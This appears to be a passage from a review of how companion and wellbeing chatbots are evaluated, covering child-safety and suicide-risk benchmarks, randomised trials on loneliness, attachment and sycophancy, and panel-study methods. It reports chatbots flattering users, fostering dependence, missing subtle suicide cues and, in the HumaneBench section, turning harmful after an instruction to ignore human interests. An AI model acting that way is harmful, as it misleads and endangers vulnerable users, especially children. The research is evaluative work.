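An AI judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, arranged like a flow chart and mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, kept a supportive tone and stayed within the proper limits of an AI system. The questions on each topic start with the most serious failing, and a "yes" settles the rating for that topic, so a developer can see exactly what went wrong. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if it has none of the listed failings.

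Clinicians who applied this rubric to the same conversations had an agreement score of 0.77, corrected for chance, out of a maximum of 1. The AI judge agreed with the clinicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, so for this narrow task it is about as good as another clinician.

The simulated users are less convincing. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians checked conversations from an earlier version. In most conversations, the users showed the level of suicide risk they were instructed to, but they disclosed it exactly as openly as instructed in only a minority. A person who barely hints at suicidal thoughts is the hardest case for a chatbot, so a benchmark with too few such users is too easy.

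Psychologists can play the user instead, as they do in the longer test conversations in mPACT, a benchmark described in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Leading AI labs pay its maker, Mpathic, for advice on how their models should behave in such conversations, so the company has a commercial interest in this market.

### Tests made for minors

Several teams have built benchmarks for children. In KORA, one of the broadest, one AI model plays a child and another grades the conversation. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models from nine providers failed almost half of the scenarios on average. They did best on bias, hate and harm to society, which the industry has worked on for years. They averaged 27 percent on parasocial attachment (a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot) and 28 percent on handling mental health.

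The same project then tested 11 consumer apps through their ordinary interfaces, with default settings. According to KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47 percent of 1,144 conversations failed, and the apps' grades ranged from B to E. One app told a simulated lonely 10-year-old, "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." The team also checked 22 features of each product, such as account settings and privacy policies, and these looked better than the conversations. Relying on the kind of paperwork that China's Article 23 requires is therefore risky, because an inspector who checked only the safeguards would have formed too favourable a view of the apps.

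A model's score can depend on whether it is told the user's age. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the 13 models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models were told that the user was a child of that age, all of them scored above 3.8 and the best scored 4.98. Herlin reports a similar effect, an average gain of 26 percentage points. A provider that quotes the higher figure also needs to show that its product can tell which users are children.

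Other tests focus on dangers that build up during a conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 dialogues in which a safe reply depends on what came before. Of the 13 open-weight models tested, even the best on these dialogues often failed under "relational pressure". *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise risks to children before they turn into explicit harm.

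### Tests of wellbeing in general

Some benchmarks try to cover a good life as a whole. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including close relationships, mental and physical health, money and faith. AI judges grade the answers, and the overall score is a geometric mean, which is lower when scores are uneven across areas. With just two areas, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30. Excellent advice about money therefore can't fully make up for terrible advice about friends. Scoring this way is sensible, but like including faith, it depends on a judgement about what makes a life go well.

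HumaneBench tests how easily models stop behaving well, using 800 scenarios under three conditions, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but two thirds became harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. Companion apps often instruct a general model to play a particular character, so a model's good score without those instructions may not apply to the character.

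The largest of these tests, described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, covers 809 behaviours, some beneficial and some harmful. Each model has six conversations per behaviour, three with a simulated teenager and three with a simulated adult, which makes 48,540 conversations across ten models. On psychological matters, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.8 percent of the tests for beneficial behaviours, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 44.6 percent of the tests for harmful ones. The rate at which they gave emotional support without encouraging dependence was 20 percentage points lower for teenagers than for adults.

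These figures come from a stress test in which the simulated user has a hidden aim of drawing out the failure. The MIT team points out that they aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The majority view of an outside expert panel matched the AI judge in 83.3 percent of cases, but on some behaviours the panel's members agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

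The benchmarks also disagree about which behaviours matter most. INTIMA treats human-like expression as a problem, but in Herlin's comparison of models, avoiding it explained only about 1 percent of the variation in overall safety scores, while referring the child to an adult explained 77 percent. In KORA's later test of apps, refusing to flatter the child was the best predictor, and referral to an adult was a weaker one. The Herlin and KORA results are correlations between one part of a benchmark and its total, so they don't show how these behaviours relate to children's wellbeing.

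### What a failed test can prove

A benchmark can refute a claim of protection before outcomes are known. If protecting suicidal teenagers requires a chatbot to recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent, a chatbot that keeps missing such statements lacks the required capability. Following real teenagers for a year to find that out would be unnecessary and wrong. An app that promises a 10-year-old never to leave does the opposite of the guidance on emotional boundaries that China's Article 10 requires. Under New York's law, a test conversation is close to direct evidence of a violation.

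Developers can also run the same scenarios on an old and a new version of a system to see quickly whether a safeguard has disappeared. Simulated users let developers test situations in which no researcher could ethically place a child.

A failed test is only as strong as evidence against a system as the argument that the missing behaviour is necessary for protecting wellbeing. In emotional conversations, the models in ImpactBench avoided soliciting further engagement 1.7 percent of the time, but some of their invitations to keep talking may have been harmless or even useful. INTIMA can count a follow-up question against a model as an attempt to retain the user, while VERA-MH requires follow-up questions when someone hints at suicide. A regulator who wants to reject a product because of a failed test should choose behaviours whose importance clinicians don't dispute.

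Scores also become less informative once developers train for them. Arif and colleagues trained their own model with feedback derived from the benchmark's AI judge, and acknowledge that its higher scores may partly reflect the judge's preferences. At least some of the improvement was real, since three human annotators each preferred the new model's reply to the strongest existing model's in 53 to 56 of 90 comparisons. But a company whose launch depends on a score has more reason than academics do to tailor its model to the test. Belli and colleagues warn that developers could fit a model to VERA-MH's published personas, or report only their best results, unless someone independent checks.

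### From a good score to a good year

Suppose Nora's chatbot passes every one of these tests. Four further things would have to be true before anyone could conclude that it protects her from loneliness:

- The replies she gets in real use are as good as the tested ones.
- She reacts to them as the authors of the rubric assumed.
- The effects of single conversations add up over the year instead of fading or reversing.
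- The benefit outweighs whatever the chatbot displaces, such as sleep or time with friends.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) provides some evidence that real replies can be worse than tested ones. Researchers at the organisation, which assesses technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine and posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, covering 13 mental health conditions. When a tester stated a suicidal thought outright in a single message, the chatbots generally gave crisis numbers and suggested talking to a trusted adult. In longer conversations, where symptoms emerged gradually, the replies got much worse. One tester told Meta AI about sometimes throwing up after meals. Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude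 was better than the others at connecting scattered symptoms and harder to distract, but the researchers judged all four chatbots unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health.

The report gives examples rather than failure rates, and it does not separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its subtlety. The short tests used explicit statements and the long ones used hints, so either difference could explain the result. Arif and colleagues come closer to isolating length, because their simulated child asks five questions in a row and the judge scores every reply. The weaker models deteriorated over those five turns, while the stronger ones stayed nearly level. Most of the decline came from generic refusals and a loss of warmth rather than more harmful content. The problem that Common Sense Media found in 2025 may therefore be partly solved in stronger models. However, five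 questions take only a few minutes, so the test does not show whether those models would stay level over an hour-long conversation like Nora's.

A product also differs from the model it uses. VERA-MH starts every conversation from scratch, whereas a companion chatbot may remember months of what a user has confided. The benchmark doesn't account for pop-up warnings or staff who step in either, so a real product could be safer than its score suggests. Outsiders would need the companies' logs to check how closely the scenarios match real use, and Herlin has asked for anonymised data.

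### Two hundred evenings

Even a realistic benchmark reports a rate per conversation, and a regular user has a great many conversations. Suppose a safeguard holds in 99.5 percent of them, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 200 conversations is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63,

or 63 percent. At five evenings a week, Nora reaches 200 conversations in about nine months. To keep her chance of ever meeting a failure below 5 percent, the safeguard could fail at most once in about 3,900 conversations.

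VERA-MH's recommended run consists of 200 conversations, so a safeguard that fails at this rate has a 37 percent chance of completing it without a failure.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. In an extreme case, the safeguard might fail every evening for one user in 200, perhaps because she never says outright what is wrong, and never fail for anyone else. The overall score would still be 99.5 percent, the same as if failures were independent and 63 percent of users experienced at least one. A regulator would probably want to treat these two situations very differently, but could not tell them apart from the overall score.

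How much a single failure matters depends on the harm. One reply that encourages self-harm could be catastrophic, while one flattering remark will probably do no harm. For loneliness and dependence, the greater worry is that replies which each pass the benchmark could still do harm when repeated over many conversations.

### When people don't use good answers well

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether good medical answers reach the people who need them. The study gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of an illness, such as a sudden, severe headache in a 20-year-old student. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally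 would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

The three models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average when given the full descriptions directly. People who used those models identified one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did worse than the group without them. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. People also often left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models made errors too. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and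 the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions for which people using the models scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 300 simulated conversations, in which an AI model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real users. For choosing what to do, a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulated patients' scores corresponded to a difference of only two or three points in real people's scores.

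These models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. They may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users. The participants were also adults imagining an illness, not children confiding in a companion. We therefore can't tell from this study how large the gap would be for Nora, but it is a strong reason not to assume there would be none.

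Many of the responses that wellbeing benchmarks reward also help only if the user acts on them. Telling a child to talk to a trusted adult earns a good mark whether or not the child does it, and Common Sense Media lists follow-through among the things its researchers did not assess. Even a user who follows the advice may not get help. KORA's testers found that Meta AI had referred a simulated teenager with anorexia to a helpline that has been disconnected since 2023.

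### What builds up and what gets displaced

None of these benchmarks runs for close to a year. INTIMA scores one reply and VERA-MH stops after 30 turns. KORA says that its short conversations miss what weeks of use can do, such as the slow growth of an attachment. Belli and colleagues similarly say that a reply that is safe once can become harmful if the chatbot keeps giving it within a conversation. "I'm always here to listen" might comfort a child on a bad night. A score for that one conversation can't show whether, after 200 evenings, the line has become her reason for not ringing anyone else or she has stopped noticing it.

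The last condition depends on what the user would have done without the AI system, which a benchmark does not include. Suppose two children have identical, faultless conversations with the system, but one would otherwise have been at football practice and the other would have lain awake worrying. Their transcripts would get the same score.

Better replies could even make displacement worse. The psychiatrists who worked with Common Sense Media found GPT-5's personalised advice quite helpful, yet the report warns that feeling uniquely understood may discourage teenagers from seeking human support. If that is right, a change that raises a chatbot's score could also increase the time children spend with it. The warning is a clinical judgement, not a measured effect. The MIT team calls linking benchmark performance to real outcomes an essential next step. Until someone does that, we can't tell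 from a chatbot's full marks whether a year of using it left Nora more or less lonely.

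## What have randomised trials of chatbots found?

Unlike a benchmark, a randomised trial can estimate how a group of people would have fared without a chatbot, though it can't show this for one person such as Nora. Researchers have published several trials with hundreds or thousands of participants. Over two to six weeks, ordinary chatbots had little or no detectable effect on adults' loneliness and general wellbeing, and the small changes were sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The trials found clearer differences between chatbot designs, mostly in how attached users became and how they felt about the people around them.

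### The comparison group decides the question

Researchers can randomise who gets a chatbot, which chatbot they get, or a single feature of how it behaves. The result is a difference between groups, so it depends as much on what the comparison group does as on the chatbot. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), some participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics, and others wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group felt happier than the journal group immediately afterwards. Both groups had reflected on the same topics, so the difference came from the chatbot's side of the conversation. No group talked to a friend instead, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is a good substitute for one.

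Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to their university's account, *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026). One group texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted each other, and by about 2 percent in both the chatbot and journal groups, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. Without the other two groups, a company could have advertised the 2 percent fall as a benefit of the chatbot.

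Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' did, and chatting with it eased bad moods. A benchmark that rewards supportive replies might well have ranked Sam above the human partners.

Chatbots did better in other experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review also notes two weaknesses in the comparison by Li's team: the student pairs had met briefly face to face, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Who the human partner is probably matters too. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow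 student on the same campus can become a friend, which is much less likely with a stranger in an experiment.

Most of these students weren't very lonely to begin with, and Dunn suggests that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. There is too little evidence to tell. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants in total, some of which may have used robots rather than chatbots. The estimated reduction in loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57, which would be an enormous benefit, to an increase of 1.23, which would be a serious harm.

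### With and without a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

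Only 155 people completed the study. With a sample of that size, a 95 percent interval extends about 0.3 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so Replika could have modestly helped or harmed users without the researchers detecting it.

The best evidence for an improvement comes from Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. They gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood and suggests exercises, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. After six weeks, the Flourish group scored higher on positive mood (d = 0.33). Their loneliness had also fallen slightly faster, and their sense of belonging had grown. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

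Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that the mere feeling of receiving support may explain part of the benefit. A larger problem is that the results are a poor guide to apps that earn money by keeping users talking, because Flourish deliberately sends its users back to other people.

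Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new messages on participants' ChatGPT accounts. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The trial found no significant effect on general wellbeing or emotional state at either point.

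This result is interesting but fragile. The effect was only a third of the size that Zhao and colleagues had designed the trial to detect, and small effects that barely reach significance are often overestimates. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14 days, which may have influenced their answers. By the end of the main study, 26 percent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but adjustment can't fully replace the missing answers.

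Still, this trial measured how AI affects people who had already made it part of their lives, which most of the others did not. Of these participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. If an assistant can replace some work conversations with colleagues, a companion chatbot might replace much more human contact, but this trial didn't test one.

### People followed the advice and were no better off

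Benchmarks score the quality of a chatbot's advice, whether or not anyone follows it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a chatbot gives advice. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal matter concerning health, work or relationships, with varying instructions to the model, and a ninth discussed hobbies.

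Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who had also picked up some suggestions. The advice was safe by professional standards. Only 0.09 percent of the model's replies looked potentially harmful on review, and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone. But at the follow-up the advice groups were no better off than the hobby group, and immediately after the conversation their wellbeing had been lower.

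The model gave safe advice and most people acted on it, but they showed no measurable benefit compared with people who chatted with it about gardening. A regulator should therefore be wary of inferring a benefit from the quality of a chatbot's replies, even when users follow its advice. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

### Chatbots built as treatment

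*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, found more randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots than of companion chatbots, for which the evidence consists largely of surveys and interviews. In the first trial of a mental health chatbot, students used Woebot, which taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning unhelpful thoughts. After two weeks, their depression had fallen by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who only received information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Their anxiety had not fallen more than that of the other students.

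The best-known trial of a generative chatbot is the 2025 study of Therabot by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth. It involved 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder, who either used Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Depression fell about 0.85 standard deviations more in the Therabot group. Comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having any chatbot to talk to. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) can separate them because it assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone.

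These findings are hard to apply to companion chatbots. Depressed adults start with high symptom scores that have plenty of room to fall, whereas most children who try a companion have no disorder, and the worry is that they'll get worse. A therapy chatbot also follows a method and has an intended end point. Iowa's abandoned trial condition would have applied to products for which such trials already existed.

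### Liking falls while attachment grows

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) went furthest in treating a chatbot's friendliness as a dose that could be varied. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports two studies with 3,534 British adults in total. The researchers wanted versions of one model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user, through jokes, pretended emotions, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the friendship.

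They produced these versions by steering. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained a steering vector, v, which is a direction in this space of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activations, h:

h′ = h + λv.

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest at λ = +1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. Five settings between these extremes gave five chatbots. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less precise and easier for participants to override in conversation.

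In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In the other study, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

Plotting an outcome against λ gives a dose-response curve, like those used for drugs. The curves for appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5 and then fell, because people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, which is closer to the most attractive setting than to the coldest or the warmest. Commercial chatbots had been getting friendlier since 2023.

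Over the month, people came to enjoy the chatbot less but mind leaving it more, a pattern that addiction researchers describe as "wanting" without "liking". In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points. People also came to feel less understood. Separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, was about six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster.

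About 23 percent of participants showed this pattern individually. It was roughly four percentage points more common with relationship-seeking versions, or one additional person for every 23 users. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one additional person for every 11 users.

Sadness at parting increased for every version, even the cold ones, and mostly in the final week, when participants knew they would soon lose access. Part of the increase may have come from losing a daily routine. The difference between versions is better evidence, since all participants were about to lose access. The "dependency" label refers to two trend lines and isn't a diagnosis.

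After four weeks, none of this had affected wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). This null result is far more informative than the one for Replika, because the intervals are narrow enough to exclude all but very small average differences. But the trial compared the two versions with each other, so it doesn't show that either is harmless.

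People who discussed emotional matters for the month finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off, while the politics group had improved. That second comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

Laws differ on how much growing attachment matters when wellbeing hasn't declined. It would hardly count as "severe" psychological harm under California's SB 1119. But Article 10 of the Chinese Measures lists warning of excessive dependence as a separate capability, so a Chinese regulator could take an interest in the attachment scores before anyone's wellbeing had changed.

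### Why "heavier users fared worse" is not a randomised finding

Fang and colleagues had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, giving nine groups. In their revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned condition on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

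The trial randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how many minutes to spend beyond the required five, so the link between heavier use and worse outcomes is the same kind of evidence as an ordinary survey would give, with better measurement. Suppose a participant, Nora, quarrelled with her best friend in the second week. She would probably have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, and the analysis would have linked the two even if the chatbot had done nothing. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because the quarrel came later. Heavy use may well be harmful, but to test this with a randomised trial, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example with a daily limit of ten minutes for some people and an hour for others.

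Adjusting for minutes of use can also distort comparisons between randomly assigned groups. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people with voice chatbots were slightly less lonely than people with text, after adjusting for time spent. But the assigned chatbot affected how long people talked, with daily averages of 4.35 minutes for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice. If a voice harms people by drawing them into longer conversations, comparing users with equal minutes removes that harm from the result. Randomisation protects the simple comparison between everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text.

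Average loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, as did contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused these changes.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues indirectly tests the theory that heavy use causes loneliness. If the theory were right, heavy users should have gained most from giving up AI. The benefit did not vary with daily use, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more. The daily use result is weak evidence against the theory, because participants estimated their own use, and people are bad at such estimates.

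Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human-like also reported that it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a key mechanism, but they did not randomise how human-like the chatbot seemed. The correlation also appeared, more weakly, in the control group, where people who attributed a mind to their word games reported that the games had affected their relationships more. This suggests that some people give higher ratings to everything. Seeing a mind in the software did not correlate with scores on the social health scale in either group.

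### Assigned use and actual use

In the main study by Zhao and colleagues, 81 percent of the people in the 14-day group who stayed to the end avoided AI completely. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed instructions. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of being told to stop using AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of stopping.

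Leaving out the cheats would not fix this. People who can't go two weeks without ChatGPT probably differ from those who can, perhaps in how lonely they are, and dropping them from one group but not the other would bring back the confounding that randomisation had removed. A better method keeps everyone in and scales the result up. If being told to stop affects only those who obey,

effect of assignment = share who comply × effect on those who comply.

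With this trial's figures, the effect on people who actually stopped would be about 0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because someone who slipped once in 14 days may still have got most of the benefit.

For a law about safeguards, the effect of assignment is often more useful. Suppose a provider adds a reminder to take a break, and the loneliest children switch it off. An analysis of only the children who left it on could make the reminder look excellent, but it would leave out the children the law is meant to protect. Comparing everyone who received the new version with everyone who received the old one would include them.

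### How far this reaches towards Nora

Critics can object that these trials lasted weeks, while the laws are concerned with whole childhoods. The difference is even larger when measured in hours of conversation.

| Trial | Participants | Duration | Approximate time with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 adults | One session, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | 20 minutes |
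| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, about half with the app | 6 weeks | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | 2.5 hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults in the main trial | 4 weeks | 1.7 to 3.3 hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, about half with Replika | 3 weeks | At least 3.3 hours |

Nora uses her chatbot for an hour an evening, five evenings a week, so she passes all of these averages within four days and reaches about 260 hours in a year. If harm depends on accumulated hours, the typical participant in these trials never came close to the amount that worries legislators.

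The participants also used the chatbot differently. Most of these researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where adults take part in studies for money, and told people when to talk and often what to talk about. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot. A teenager who opens an app at two in the morning because she can't face school the next day is in a different situation from a 40-year-old completing a paid task. Paying people to talk may understate attachment, because it removes the choice to come back, and may overstate contact with the chatbot among people who would otherwise have deleted the app after a day.

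No published trial appears to have assigned children under 18 to a companion chatbot and then measured their loneliness or development. Every trial in the table recruited adults or university students. Trials with minors have tested other products. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed randomised trials of chatbots meant to relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour in adolescents and young adults.

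One reason for this gap is ethical, since few parents or ethics boards would let a researcher give a 13-year-old a companion chatbot that might harm her. The objection is weaker for children who already use one, because a trial would not have to expose them to a new product. Researchers could ask them to stop for a few weeks, as others have done with social media, or give half of them a version with more safeguards.

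### What a short trial can isolate

A short trial can still show what one feature does. If two groups get the same model, schedule and pay, none of these can explain a difference in their outcomes. A harm that appears within three weeks refutes the claim that the feature is harmless, though three weeks without harm wouldn't establish that it is safe.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy, which they defined as actively affirming whatever the user thinks. They assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, and analysed data from 1,364. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and style. A model also removed validating language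 from the neutral version's replies, because language models tend to flatter users even without being asked.

People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives afterwards than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with others. They also moved closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They felt better after their conversations than people who used the other versions, and their emotional wellbeing was no different, so a trial that measured only mood or wellbeing would have missed these effects.

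The result on social satisfaction is tentative. Ibrahim and colleagues registered it in advance as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main outcomes, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no significant effect. They also chose dilemmas in which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations. Even so, the study gave legislatures direct experimental evidence, without a wait of years, about a feature that New York has banned for minors and California's SB 1119 requires operators to limit.

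In a separate experiment, the team tested whether users would avoid flattery if they could. 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best. Offering a less flattering setting is therefore unlikely to protect many users, and a company that tunes its chatbot to what people prefer after one conversation will tend to make it more sycophantic.

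Short trials can also lower the priority of a suspected feature, such as memory of what users confide, which might foster dependence. When Kirk and colleagues randomised memory, participants readily noticed it, but it made almost no difference to attachment or wellbeing over four weeks. However, three hours of conversation gave the model little to remember, compared with the 260 hours that Nora's chatbot would have by the end of her year. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose chatbots forgot each conversation, expect memory to intensify the effects they found.

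## What can be learned by following users for months or years?

None of the chatbot trials lasted longer than six weeks. To find out what happens over a year, researchers have mostly had to follow people who chose to use a chatbot. In a panel study, they ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves. Unlike in a trial, people aren't randomly assigned to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could explain the results. But a panel study does show the order of events. If Nora used her chatbot more in March and felt lonelier in July, the July loneliness can't have caused the March use.

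It matters whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use came first, because lonely people may seek out chatbots, and chatbots may also make people lonely. A one-off survey can't distinguish between these explanations, since either would leave heavy users lonelier than light users. Both could also be at work in the same person.

### Lonelier children, less lonely weeks

The made-up figures below show three children at three waves. Each cell gives weekly hours with a chatbot and a loneliness score on the ULS-8.

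| Child | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 h, score 12 | 3 h, score 10 | 2 h, score 11 | 2 h, score 11 |
| Nora | 6 h, score 15 | 5 h, score 16 | 4 h, score 17 | 5 h, score 16 |
| Ben | 8 h, score 21 | 7 h, score 22 | 9 h, score 20 | 8 h, score 21 |
| Average | 5 h, score 16 | 5 h, score 16 | 5 h, score 16 | |

The children who use the chatbot more are lonelier. In the last column, loneliness is five points higher for every three additional hours of use, and the correlation across all nine cells is 0.87. Within each row the pattern reverses. When a child uses the chatbot for an hour more than before, their loneliness score is one point lower.

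Both descriptions are correct. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) point out in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that associations between people and within people can have opposite signs. The rows are usually the better guide to cause and effect. Ben's temperament and his parents' marriage may explain why he is lonelier than Ada, but if they stay the same, they can't explain why he is lonelier at wave 2 than at wave 3. The rows still don't show what came first, since Ben may chat more when he is already in a good mood.

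### Three parts of a score

Psychologists' most popular tool for this problem is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed. The model first splits every score into three parts:

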